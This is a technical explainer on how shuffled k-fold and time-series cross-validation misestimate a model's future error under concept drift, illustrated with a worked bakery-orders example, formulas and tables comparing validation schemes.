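# Why cross-validation and time-series cross-validation mislead under concept drift

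## What does a validation score estimate, and what is drift?

Cross-validation methods estimate how well a predictive model will perform on new data. The analyst sets part of the data aside, trains the model on the rest, measures its error on the part set aside, repeats this with other parts, and averages the scores. This assumes that new data will look like old data. Concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data, breaks that assumption. Schlimmer and Granger introduced the term in 1986, and it now covers anything from changing consumer tastes to new kinds of spam.

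Under drift, cross-validation tends to underestimate error. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) found this in simulations for both shuffled and time-ordered cross-validation. But whether a score is an underestimate depends on which error it is supposed to estimate, and under drift there is more than one candidate.

### Which error?

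Take a bakery that delivers bread to homes. For each order it records the number of people in the household, x, and the number of loaves, y. It collects a hundred orders a month for twelve months and trains a model f to predict y from x. A loss function turns each miss into a number; the squared error (y − f(x))² is the usual choice. The generalisation error is the expected loss of a trained model on new data. If every order, old and new, comes independently from a single distribution P, the definition is short:

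G = E[(y − f(x))²], where the training orders and the new order (x, y) all come from P.

The average E is taken over both new orders and training sets, because a different year of orders would have produced a slightly different f. Hornung and colleagues use "prediction error" only for the version that holds the training set fixed. The baker has one model, so presumably cares more about that version. But cross-validation trains a new model in every round, so it is better suited to estimating G. The prediction error and G should be similar, because G is the average prediction error across training sets.

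With a single P, the loss on orders held back from training is a nearly unbiased estimate of G. The remaining bias is pessimistic, meaning the estimate is too high on average, because a model trained on 800 orders is usually a little worse than the one the bakery will use, which is trained on all 1,200. An optimistic bias makes an estimate too low on average.

Once the orders change over time, there is no single P. Write P_t for the distribution in month t, and f_T for a model trained on months 1 to T. The generalisation error now depends on the horizon h, the time between the end of training and the moment of prediction:

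G(T, h) = E[(y − f_T(x))²], where the new order (x, y) comes from P_{T+h}.

If nothing drifts, this has the same value for every h. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured an error of this kind for language models by training a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's web text and testing the models across years. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when the test year came after the training year, as it always does in deployment, than when it came before.

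*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well neural networks perform as data age, arranges such errors in a matrix with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each evaluation period. The matrix helps separate three things people want from a validation score. Suppose the bakery trains on months 1 to 12 and will need predictions until the end of month 24.

- The error just after training is G(12, 1), a single cell: cutoff 12, month 13.
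- A frozen model is one that the bakery goes on using without retraining it. Its error over the period of use is the average along a row, from G(12, 1) to G(12, 12).
- If the bakery retrains every month, its error is the average of G(12, 1), G(13, 1) and so on up to G(23, 1). These cells lie one step off the diagonal, each in a different row.

Suppose, for illustration, that the error is 10 in month 13 and that a frozen model's error rises by 1 each month after that. Its average error over months 13 to 24 is 15.5. If monthly retraining keeps the error at 10, a validation score of 10 is exactly right for a bakery that retrains and about a third too low for one that does not.

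Some real systems are retrained regularly and others are not. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a model that scores loans each year from 2010 to 2018 after retraining on the preceding three years. Hornung and colleagues note that official statistics agencies often apply a model for long periods without updating it. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared the two policies on news summarisation. They trained one model in January 2012 and never updated it, and they updated another every month. The gap between the two widened, and on later months the model that was not updated had 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

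A model is "frozen" when its fitted parameters stay fixed. A model that predicts tomorrow's sales from today's can receive new sales figures every evening and still be frozen. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), machine learning practitioners commonly give a model new data as inputs but retrain it only occasionally.

### Splitting twelve months

The table applies the usual validation schemes to the bakery's twelve monthly blocks.

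| Scheme | Training data | Test data | Scores to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 12-fold cross-validation | 1,100 random orders from all months | the other 100 orders, also from all months | 12 |
| Time-series cross-validation, growing window | month 1; months 1–2; … ; months 1–11 | month 2; month 3; … ; month 12 | 11 |
| Time-series cross-validation, rolling three-month window | months 1–3; months 2–4; … ; months 9–11 | month 4; month 5; … ; month 12 | 9 |
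| Last-block validation | months 1–11 | month 12 | 1 |
| Last-block validation with a one-month buffer | months 1–10 | month 12 | 1 |

Shuffled k-fold cross-validation randomly splits the orders into k parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. With twelve parts, each part holds about eight orders from each month, so a model that predicts a June order has trained on about ninety other June orders and on orders from July to December. Some analysts don't shuffle and instead make each month its own part. This blocked variant still trains on the future, because it predicts month 5 with a model trained on months 1–4 and 6–12.

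Time-series cross-validation never does that. The analyst trains the model on the past, scores its predictions for the next block, adds that block to the training set and repeats, then averages the scores. This is also called prequential validation, short for "predictive sequential". Strictly, the prequential method moves forward one observation at a time, but with slow models people usually move in blocks. Forecasters call it a rolling origin, and *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of that field, describes it as extending a single split to many successive ones. A rolling window, unlike a growing one, drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one. This can help when old data are misleading, but with a short series it leaves little to train on.

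Last-block validation makes one split and tests on the most recent stretch of data. Many papers call it out-of-sample validation or holdout. A buffer is a stretch of data that the analyst leaves out between the training and test sets to imitate a delay before the model is used. In the table's last row, month 11 goes unused, so the test measures error two months after training ends instead of one. Hornung and colleagues advise basing the buffer's width on how long the model will stay in use, and they warn against testing too far ahead because the distant future may change unpredictably. Time-series cross-validation can also use a buffer, but this leaves one fewer score.

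### What changes, and in what pattern

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so that P_t(x, y) differs from P_{t+1}(x, y). Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x), drift can change P(x), P(y given x), or both.

Feature drift is a change in P(x) while P(y given x) stays fixed. For example, when families move into a new housing estate, the bakery gets more orders from households of five, but a household of five still buys as many loaves as before. Other papers call this covariate shift or virtual drift. Label drift is a change in P(y given x). For example, the mix of households stays the same, but people start eating less bread, so a household of five orders three loaves instead of four.

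In much of machine learning, "label shift" means a change in P(y), the overall frequency of the outcomes, with P(x given y) fixed. Lu and colleagues call this prior probability shift. In their simulation results, Hornung and colleagues instead use "label shift" for a change in P(y given x), which is label drift as defined here. A change in P(y) can also change P(y given x). Suppose that 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. When 10% of a doctor's patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08/0.26, or 31%. In an epidemic, when 30% of patients have flu, the probability is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. Only the frequency of flu changed at the source, but this also changed P(y given x) and the share of patients who cough, so both label drift and feature drift occurred.

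Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Incremental drift is steady change in one direction, as when households order slightly less bread every month for years. Abrupt drift is a sudden change, as when a supermarket opens next door and takes a fifth of the bakery's sales within days. Recurring drift is a return to earlier conditions, as when a rival bakery closes for repairs and its customers come over until it reopens.

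Some changes in the data are not drift. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) excludes random noise, because the source that generates the data is still the same. She also excludes seasonality with known timing, but counts it as drift if the timing is uncertain. For example, ice cream sales peak in summer, but the date of the peak depends on the weather, so a seller cannot predict it from the calendar alone.

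### Drift is not dependence

People often distrust shuffled cross-validation on time series because neighbouring observations resemble each other. This is serial dependence, which is different from drift and can exist without it. If tomorrow's temperature anomaly is always 0.9 times today's plus a random error, neighbouring days are alike, but the rule never changes. Such a series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not depend on the date. Drift can also occur without serial dependence. If a coin slowly wears down on one side, its tosses are independent of each other, but the probability of heads changes.

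Dependence between observations does not always invalidate cross-validation. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that standard k-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values, provided the models' errors are uncorrelated. The analyst splits the series into rows, each holding a few past values and the value that followed, and shuffles them. If the past values in a row capture all the dependence, then having neighbouring rows in the training set reveals nothing about the error on the test row, and filling a gap in the middle of the series is the same task as predicting its next value. In simulations on stationary series of 200 values, k-fold gave more accurate estimates than a single out-of-sample split when the model was correctly specified.

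The condition that errors be uncorrelated matters because a model with too few past values leaves a pattern in its errors, and k-fold then underestimates the true error, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* explains. The remedy is to test the errors for leftover correlation, for instance with the Ljung–Box test, and to improve the model if there is any. The R function CVar, by Caceres and Hyndman, runs k-fold for autoregressive models and has a setting for this test. The danger comes from models that are too simple. Bergmeir writes in his summary in *Forecasting* that the condition holds especially when models overfit.

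Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes part of this. Write each value as a predictable part plus an error, y = μ + ε, and let m be the prediction from a model trained without that value. The squared prediction error is ε² + (μ − m)² + 2(μ − m)ε. The first two terms are the noise and the model's own inaccuracy, which validation is meant to measure. The estimate is unbiased only if the third term averages to zero, as it does with independent data. In an autoregression, ε affects all later values, and the model was trained on those values, so m and ε can be correlated. Lusompa shows that this may happen even if every error has mean zero given all the errors before it, a stronger condition than lack of correlation. According to Lusompa, the earlier proofs examined the variance of the predictions and overlooked the cross term. The bias can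 differ between candidate models, so it can also change which one is selected.

This looks like a fair correction for short series and a minor one for long series because, as Lusompa notes, the bias disappears as the series grows. More data does not remove drift. If the bakery recorded ten thousand orders a month instead of a hundred, it would know months 1 to 12 much better, but month 13 would differ from them just as much. The theorem of Bergmeir and colleagues does not help here because it applies only to stationary series.

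### The matching principle

Hornung and colleagues give a rule for judging any validation scheme, whatever the structure of the data. The test data in each round should resemble the new observations the model will be applied to, and the training data should resemble the whole data set used to train the final model. Thomas and colleagues describe an early case that broke the first half of this rule. In a handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the American standards institute, census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test samples. Systems with an error below 1% on held-out samples from the census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing.

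For the bakery, shuffled k-fold satisfies the rule about training data almost fully, because each model trains on eleven-twelfths of the orders from every month. It fails the rule about test data, which come from months 1 to 12, but the model will be used from month 13 onward. Time-series cross-validation with a growing window tests each model on later months than it trained on, but its first model trains on one month of orders and the bakery's final model trains on twelve. Last-block validation comes closest to satisfying both rules, because it trains on eleven months and tests on the month nearest to the period of use. Whether that is close enough depends on which error the bakery wants to estimate. If the model will stay frozen for a year, month 12 may resemble month 13 much more than it resembles month 24.

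Nobody has data from month 13 yet, so judging that the test data resemble it always requires some assumption about the future. Žliobaitė observes that most methods for learning under drift assume the next observation will come from the same source as the latest ones, and that their designers rarely say so. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when the supermarket opens in month 13, and no split of the first twelve months can reveal the resulting error.

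## Why does shuffled k-fold cross-validation understate future error?

Shuffling gives every part of the bakery's orders the same mix of months. Write Q for this mixture of the year's distributions:

Q = (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_12) / 12

The training and test parts are both samples from Q, which is an average over the past year. The score therefore estimates how well a model trained on Q predicts unseen orders from Q. But the bakery needs predictions for month 13, and no round tests a model on a month later than all of its training months.

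Baranovski (2026) proves in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* that the total variation distance from a single month to such a mixture is at most the average of its distances to the months in the mixture. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the distance between two of the bakery's months is at most 0.02 times the number of months separating them. Then month 13 is within 0.02 of month 12, but the limit on its distance from Q is 0.13, because it is on average 6.5 months away from the months of the past year. If the loss on an order is never more than 100, a model's expected loss in month 13 can differ from its expected loss under Q by up to 13.

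The shuffled score is usually too low because the bakery fits the model to Q, so the model tends to do better on Q than on other distributions, including that of month 13. The limit does not explain this, since it applies in both directions. The score can be too high if month 13 is easier to predict, for instance because orders have become less erratic.

### A level that rises steadily

Suppose the bakery also supplies cafés, and the average café order grows by a loaves a month. An order at time t, in months since the start of the year, is

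y = c + a·t + ε

where c is the level at the start and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Take the simplest possible model, which always predicts the mean of its training orders. If the training period has length T and there are enough orders to ignore estimation error, the prediction is c + aT/2, the level at the midpoint.

Under shuffling, the test orders come from random moments between 0 and T. The variance of a uniformly random moment is T²/12, so

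expected shuffled score = σ² + a²T²/12

A new order at horizon h has the level c + a(T + h), which is a(T/2 + h) above the prediction, so

true error = σ² + a²(T/2 + h)²

The second term in each line is the drift component, the part of the squared error that comes from the change in the process. Just after training, at h = 0, the true drift component is a²T²/4, which is three times the drift component in the cross-validation score, whatever the slope or the length of the training period.

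If café orders rise by one loaf a month for twelve months, the drift component of the shuffled score is 12. The drift component of the real error is 36 just after training and 81 three months later. Taking square roots gives a typical miss of about 3.5 loaves in the score, compared with real misses of 6 and then 9. If the bakery doesn't retrain the model during the next year, the drift component averages 156 over that year, thirteen times the score's.

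The score is so low because it includes June and July, when the average café order is close to the yearly mean and the model is nearly right. The model's largest misses, six loaves, fall on the first and last days of the year. Its error on future orders starts at that size and grows. Time-series cross-validation never trains on later orders, but it does little better on this example because it also averages in the errors of models trained early in the year, when little change had built up.

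The factor of three applies only to the drift component, so noise makes the relative gap between the shuffled score and the true error smaller. If the noise variance is 100, the shuffled score is 112 and the true error just after training is 136, so the score is 18% too low. Three months later the true error is 181 and the score is 38% too low.

### Interpolation in time

Unlike a model that always predicts the mean, most models in practical use can treat June differently from December if one of their inputs reveals the period. A decision tree, for example, cuts its inputs into intervals and predicts the training mean within each. If the café model is a decision tree with the date as an input, it can learn a separate mean for every month, because each month has about ninety orders in the training set. It then predicts a June test order from other June orders, and misses the June level by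 at most half a loaf. The formula above still applies, with T = 1 month instead of 12, and the drift component in the shuffled score falls from 12 to 0.08.

After December, the tree has no interval for the new dates, so it keeps predicting December's mean. Three months later, the drift component of its error is 12.25. The tree is still a much better model than the yearly mean, but its cross-validation score understates the drift component by a factor of 147, compared with about 7 for the yearly mean.

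Deleting the date column does not prevent this, because other inputs can reveal the period. Suppose the price of flour climbs steadily through the year, then drops back at New Year to where it began and stays there. A tree that splits on this price can tell the months apart as well as one that splits on the date, but in the new year the price-based tree predicts last January's orders. The table gives the drift component for each model.

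| Model of café orders | Shuffled k-fold score | Just after training | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all training orders | 12 | 36 | 81 |
| Tree that splits on the date | 0.08 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| Tree that splits on the flour price | 0.08 | 132 | 210 |
| Straight line through the date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two trees have identical shuffled scores, although just after training one is nearly right and the other is off by about twelve loaves. The straight line has no drift component because it extrapolates the rise, but this holds only while the rise continues.

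Analysts often cannot check for this problem. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 datasets from popular tabular benchmarks and found 53 that may contain drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 had timestamps that would allow a split by date.

In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from about 3.88 million sensor records, logged once a second between August 2024 and June 2025. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the test data's mean. On random splits, two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost, reached 0.99 and 0.98. When trained on earlier records and tested on later ones, they fell to −0.36 and −0.10. For nearly every test record, a random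 split puts a record from seconds earlier or later into the training set, so a flexible model only has to fill in small gaps. Linear models with a penalty on large coefficients are much less able to do this, and they did better on the chronological split than on the random one.

Drift is not the only cause of the collapse. Records one second apart are nearly identical, so a random split would overstate the tree models' accuracy even if the ship's operating conditions never changed. R² can also exaggerate the fall, because drift adds to the variance that the model's errors are compared with. Suppose the noise variance of café orders is 4. Over the whole year, the variance of the orders is 16 and the tree that splits on the date leaves 4.08 unexplained, so its R² is 0.74. Within any single month, the variance of the orders is only 4.08, so the same tree with the same errors has an R² of 0.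 A narrower range of fuel use in the later records could have lowered R² on the icebreaker in this way, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would have lowered R² for the linear models too.

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated series whose mean wandered at random. Shuffled cross-validation underestimated the unexplained share of variance by 0.096 on average. Blocked cross-validation, which does not shuffle, underestimated it by 0.025. Blocking removes most of the test points' close neighbours from the training set, so the difference is consistent with models interpolating in time under shuffling. But a test fold scattered over the whole series also has a larger variance than a continuous block, and this alone lowers the unexplained share.

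Some types of model gain more than others from having close neighbours in the training data. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) scored several detectors of attacks on power grids with shuffled folds, and again with a rolling origin. One detector, a neural network, took the current time window and the four before it as inputs. Among four additional models, it had the highest macro-F1 (a classification score with a maximum of 1) under shuffling, at 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87 with a rolling origin. A linear model fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The network's inputs for neighbouring windows mostly overlap, which may be why shuffling helped it so much.

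*Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) measured the gap between test days and training days in a task that reconstructs the state of the ocean. Under a random split by day, every test day had a training day within one or two days. Under a split that runs forward in time, the nearest training day was 61 to 120 days away. The models under study had about half the temperature error of a simple nearest-neighbour method on the random split, but were less accurate than that method on the forward split.

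In online shops, people's habits carry over between neighbouring observations. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) measured the share of steps from one product to the next in the test data that also occurred in the training data. In two of three datasets, this share was much lower when the training period ended before the test period began. The split made little difference in the third dataset, which covered only 18 days. According to the paper, random splits are appropriate only if users' preferences are long-term and mostly static.

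### Noise that grows

If café orders become more erratic over time, shuffled cross-validation understates future error even for a model that predicts the average order exactly at every moment, past and future. Suppose the noise variance starts at 4 and rises by 1 a month. Over the twelve months of training it averages 10, which is the model's shuffled score. The true error is 16 just after training and 19 three months later. In general, if the variance rises by b a month, the shuffled score from T months of data is b(T/2 + h) lower than the true error h months after training.

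This gap grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas the drift component from a rising level grows with the square of the horizon. Retraining brings a model closer to a level that has moved, but it cannot remove noise, so the true error stays high however often the bakery retrains. If the level and the noise both rise as in these examples, the model that predicts the yearly mean has a shuffled score of 22, but its true error is 52 just after training and 100 three months later.

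In Hornung and colleagues' simulation of label drift, the average outcome and the noise variance both depended linearly on time, so the optimism they found can come from either source. Schnaubelt simulated changes in noise variance alone and found little bias from shuffling. But his score divides the squared error by the variance of the test data, which largely cancels out a change in the scale of the noise. In one of his two cases, the noise also shrank over time instead of growing.

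A process can also become harder to predict without any change in the noise. Take a series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus noise, and let φ change slowly. Leaving out a correction for curvature, Schnaubelt's approximation for a model trained on n observations is

R² ≈ φ_v² − (φ_v − φ_m)² − (1 − φ_m²)/n

where φ_m is the coefficient in the middle of the training period and φ_v is the coefficient at the time of the test. The first term is the best R² that any model could reach at that time. The second is the cost of having learned an outdated coefficient, and the third is estimation error, which vanishes as n grows. Suppose φ falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.6 during training and n is large. Averaged over the training period, as in a shuffled score, R² is 0.49. Just after training it is 0.35. Only about 0.007 of this drop comes from the outdated coefficient. The rest arises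 because the past now carries less information about the next value, and a model with the correct coefficient would lose nearly as much.

### More folds, repetition and stratification

The usual ways to improve a cross-validation estimate don't change the mixture Q. Using more folds makes each training set larger, which reduces the pessimistic bias. In the café example with a noise variance of 100, the expected score is 112.19 with two folds, 112.10 with twelve, and 112.09 with one fold per order. The true error just after training is 136.09. More folds therefore move the score slightly further from the true error, because the pessimistic bias was offsetting a little of the optimism.

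Repeating the procedure with new shuffles averages out the luck of a particular split, but Hornung and colleagues repeated their 8-fold cross-validation ten times and it was still too optimistic in most settings with drift. Chittamuru and colleagues describe an oil-tanker study by Xie and colleagues (2023) that used ten random splits as well as 10-fold cross-validation, and reported an R² of 0.9977. The data covered 4.38 days at one record a second, so every split put records taken close together in time in both the training and test data.

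A precise shuffled score can be misleading. With 1,200 café orders, its standard error is about 4.6, so an analyst might report 112 give or take 9. The true error just after training is 24 points higher, more than five standard errors above the score. More orders would narrow the interval but not reduce this bias.

Stratification gives every fold the same proportions of some category, usually the classes that the model predicts. It prevents accidents like one mentioned in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, where all the Sundays land in the test set and none are left for training. But it also makes the folds even more alike. If the bakery stratified by month, each test fold would match Q almost exactly. *Automated Software Vulnerability Assessment with Concept Drift* (2021) compared ordinary and time-based cross-validation on models that rate software flaws, which change as new products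 and attacks appear. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance more, with or without stratification.

Comparing shuffled and time-ordered scores is flawed because time-ordered models usually train on less data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, removed this difference with a control that shuffled the rows but kept the training sets at the same small, growing sizes. A gap remained on datasets with real drift. It was close to zero on 92 datasets of currency prices, used as a check because past prices should hold no exploitable pattern.

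Blocked cross-validation by month changes the training data, which improves the error estimate much more for some models than for others. The tree that splits on the date must now predict June from May and July, and the drift component of its score rises from 0.08 to about 0.7, against a true value of 1.1 in month 13. For the model that predicts the yearly mean, the drift component rises only from 12 to 14, against a true value of 42.

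## Why does time-series cross-validation understate it too?

Time-series cross-validation never trains on future data, but its score is an average over many models, nearly all of them trained on a much shorter history than the final model will be. Under drift, a short history is an advantage because its oldest data are not very old. The early rounds are therefore easier than the final model's task, and they lower the average error.

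### The growing window

Take the café orders that rise by one loaf a month for twelve months, and the model that always predicts the mean of its training orders. In round j the model trains on months 1 to j and predicts month j + 1. Its prediction is the level in the middle of the training period, j/2 months after the start. The middle of the test month is j + 1/2 months after the start, so the prediction is too low by (j + 1)/2 loaves on average. The level also rises within the test month, which adds 1/12. The drift component of round j is therefore

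(j + 1)²/4 + 1/12

The measured drift component is 1.1 in the first round, 12.3 in the sixth and 36.1 in the eleventh, and it averages 14.8 over all eleven rounds. The final model, trained on all twelve months, has a true drift component of 36 just after training and 42.3 on average over month 13. Time-series cross-validation is therefore only slightly closer to the true value than shuffling, which gave 12. The last round alone, which is last-block validation, comes very close to the true value just after training.

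Smaller test blocks make the understatement worse. If the bakery retrains after every order, a model tested s months after the start has a drift component of s²/4. The average of s²/4 over a period of length T is T²/12, the same as with shuffled cross-validation.

This is not a coincidence, and it does not depend on the orders rising steadily. Write y_1 to y_n for the orders in sequence and m_k for the mean of the first k. Then, for any numbers whatsoever,

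Σ ((k − 1)/k) × (y_k − m_{k−1})² = Σ (y_k − m_n)²

where the left-hand sum starts at k = 2. On the left are the squared errors of a model that predicts each order from the mean of all earlier ones. Their weights, (k − 1)/k, are almost 1 after the first few orders. On the right are the squared deviations from the overall mean, which is nearly what shuffled cross-validation measures. The right-hand side stays the same if someone rearranges the orders, so the left-hand side must too. For this model, then, time-series cross-validation respects the order of the data in every round and still produces an average that hardly depends on it.

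Time-series cross-validation estimates the drift component correctly for some models. The tree that splits on the date predicts each new month from the month before, so its drift component is 1.1 both in every round and in month 13. Shuffled cross-validation gave 0.08 for this tree. Time-series cross-validation therefore removes the optimism that comes from interpolating in time, but not the optimism that comes from short histories, which affects models that give old and new data equal weight.

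*The cost of ensembling* (2025), a comparison of retail forecasting models, reports that most practitioners favour the growing window, especially for short series, because it uses the full history. Chittamuru and colleagues argue that its rounds are not comparable because the early ones have so little history, so they drop the first five of their ten partitions. Dropping the first five of the café's eleven rounds raises the score from 14.8 to 23.4, which is better but still a third too low.

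### A rolling window of fixed length

The growing window goes wrong because the age of the training data changes from round to round. A rolling window keeps it fixed. If the model trains on the latest w months and predicts the next one, the middle of the training period is always (w + 1)/2 months before the middle of the test month, so the drift component is

(w + 1)²/4 + 1/12

in every round. With four months of training it is 6.3, and it is also 6.3 for a final model that trains on months 9 to 12 and predicts month 13. The bias has gone.

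This works only if the final model trains on a window of the same width. If we validated on four-month windows and then trained on all twelve months, the score would still be 6.3, but the error in month 13 would be 42.3. Baranovski's procedure meets this condition because every round repeats the final fit, with the same width, on an earlier stretch of the record.

For short series, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* mentions a compromise that starts with a growing window and switches to a rolling one. If the café model's window grows to four months and then rolls, the average is 5.3. The first three rounds reintroduce a little of the bias.

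Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, proposed that faster drift generally calls for faster forgetting, for instance through a shorter training window. They tested this on artificial streams of 5,000 examples with windows of 20, 50 and 500. At a medium rate of drift, the window of 50 gave the lowest error. Under fast drift, naive Bayes, the simplest of their three classifiers, did best with a window of 20, but the two more complex classifiers did better with slower forgetting. No window was both short enough to be current and long enough to estimate the many drifting probabilities in the complex classifiers, so at best these classifiers could learn the few probabilities that stayed constant.

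A rolling window also doesn't correct for growing noise. Suppose the level of the orders is flat, but the noise variance starts at 4 and rises steadily by 1 a month. A four-month rolling window tests on months 5 to 12, when the noise variance averages 12. In month 13 it averages 16.5. The training data have the right age in every round, but the test data come from earlier, less noisy months.

### Early rounds have too little data

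The examples so far have ignored estimation error, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction, making it pessimistic. This bias is small in shuffled cross-validation but much larger with a growing window, because the first training set is a twelfth the size of the final one.

Suppose the bakery gives the café model nine more inputs, all unrelated to order size. The model is now a linear regression with ten coefficients. Estimating each one adds roughly σ²/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of training orders. With a noise variance of 100 and 100 orders a month, estimation adds about 10 in the first round, 2.7 on average over the eleven rounds, and 0.8 for the final model. The table combines this with the drift component for three speeds of drift.

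| Rise in café orders per month | Time-series cross-validation score | True error just after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.7 | 100.8 |
| 0.3 loaves | 104.1 | 104.1 |
| 1 loaf | 117.6 | 136.8 |

The score is too high without drift and much too low with strong drift. In the middle row it is exactly right only because two errors happen to cancel. One depends on how many orders the bakery has, and the other on how fast the orders change. With ten times as many orders a month, the score in that row would be 101.6, below the true error of 103.3.

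Hornung and colleagues saw the same switch in their simulations, where time-series cross-validation was notably pessimistic when drift was weak or absent. This may explain why advice on the method can seem contradictory. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that a growing window overestimates the error, which is true when the process doesn't change.

The pessimism can also distort the choice between models, because early rounds inflate the error of complex models more than that of simple ones. Suppose instead that the nine extra inputs reduce the noise variance by 2. Without drift, the larger model is the better one to train on twelve months, since its extra coefficients add only about 0.75 to its error. But they add about 2.5 to its average error over the eleven rounds, so time-series cross-validation would select the smaller model.

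### Tested one step ahead, used for a year

Strict prequential validation never tests a model more than one step old. If the four-month café model were updated after every order, its drift component would be 4.0. With monthly test blocks it is 6.3, because the model is up to a month old when tested. The length of the test block therefore determines which horizon the score applies to. In their simulation, Hornung and colleagues retrained only once per season (a tenth of the simulated period), partly to save computing time.

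The next table compares the drift component in the validation score with its true average over months 13 to 24, assuming orders keep rising by one loaf a month.

| Café model | Validation score | Next year, retrained monthly | Next year, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all orders so far (growing window) | 14.8 | 88.6 | 156 |
| Mean of the last four months (rolling window) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 76 |

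The rolling-window score is exactly right for a bakery that retrains every month, but about twelve times too low for one that never retrains. With a growing window, the error keeps rising even if the bakery retrains every month, because the training set keeps its old orders as new ones are added, so the average age of the data increases.

A buffer between training and testing can bring validation closer to the way a frozen model works. If the four-month model skips a month before testing, its score rises to 12.3, which is correct for the second month after training. Longer buffers would give scores for later months, but the bakery would run out of data. Only one test reaches the eighth month after training, by training on months 1 to 4 and predicting month 12, and no test reaches the ninth to twelfth months. The bakery can assume that the trend in the scores continues, or it can retrain sooner.

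### Giving old scores less weight

One remedy keeps all the rounds but makes the recent ones count for more. It comes from the study of data streams, in which examples arrive continuously and a model learns from each as it comes. The standard measure there is the prequential error, the running average of all losses since the start:

P(i) = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_i) / i

where L_k is the loss on example k, measured before the model learns from it. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, proved that this average converges to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. The theorem has two conditions. The examples must be independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and the learner must be consistent, meaning that with enough such examples its error gets as close as one likes to the Bayes error. The reason is simple.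 If the later losses settle at the Bayes error, the early, larger ones matter less and less as the average grows. Even so, the early losses can keep the average too high for a long time, so the paper proposes two ways to forget them.

The first is a sliding window, which averages only the latest w losses. Despite the similar name, this differs from a rolling training window. A rolling window limits the data that the model learns from, while a sliding window limits the scores that go into the average. The second is a fading factor α, a number slightly below 1, by which every old loss shrinks each time a new one arrives:

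P_α(i) = Σ α^(i−k) L_k / Σ α^(i−k), with both sums running from k = 1 to i

With α = 0.995, a loss from 3,000 examples ago has a weight of about 0.0000003. A fading factor needs less memory than a sliding window because it requires storing only two running sums. Gama and colleagues proved that both versions also converge on stationary data, though the fading-factor version does so only approximately.

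They also proved that, with stationary data and a large enough window, the average over all history is at least as high as the average over a sliding window. Under drift, the sliding-window average can be higher. The café's eleven growing-window scores average 14.8, but the last three average 30.5. A fading factor of 0.8 per month gives 22.4, and a factor of 0.5 gives 30.8. Forgetting older scores was originally meant to correct pessimistic estimates, but here it makes an optimistic estimate less so. All four averages are still below 36 because each gives some weight to models with shorter histories.

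The paper's drift experiments tested how well each error estimate helps detect drift, not how well it estimates future error. Gama and colleagues built four artificial streams with a sudden change partway through and ran two versions of a decision-tree learner on each. They then applied the Page–Hinkley test, a standard change detector, to the different error estimates. The test missed the change in seven of the eight combinations of stream and learner when the error was averaged over all history, but nearly always detected it when the error was computed with sliding windows or fading factors.

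Suppose a classifier's error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 32,000 examples. A thousand examples later, its average error over all history is 10.3%, while the average is 20% over a sliding window of 1,000 examples and 19.5% with a fading factor of 0.997.

*AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for streams with recurring drift, still evaluates it with the older measure, the average over all history, and calls this common practice. That average is a reasonable summary of how an algorithm did over a whole stream, but not a forecast of how it will do next.

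Forgetting older rounds also adds noise. Baranovski bounded how much worse the model chosen by rolling-window validation can be than the best candidate. One part of the bound comes from drift and shrinks as the weights move towards recent rounds. Another part comes from the randomness of the scores. This second part is smallest when all K rounds have equal weight and √K times larger when only the last round counts, which is a factor of 2.8 for the eight rounds of the café's four-month window.

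Which part matters more depends on how long changes last and how much data each period contains. In fifty years of American earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and weighting all rounds equally was slow to reflect this. Using only the last round was the best method with large samples and the worst with small ones. In sixteen years of flight delay data, the best predictor changed with the seasons and then changed back. Equal weights did best there when each month had at least 250 flights. Weights that decayed at a rate fixed in advance were never the worst of the three.

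### When a rising score means that the model is out of date

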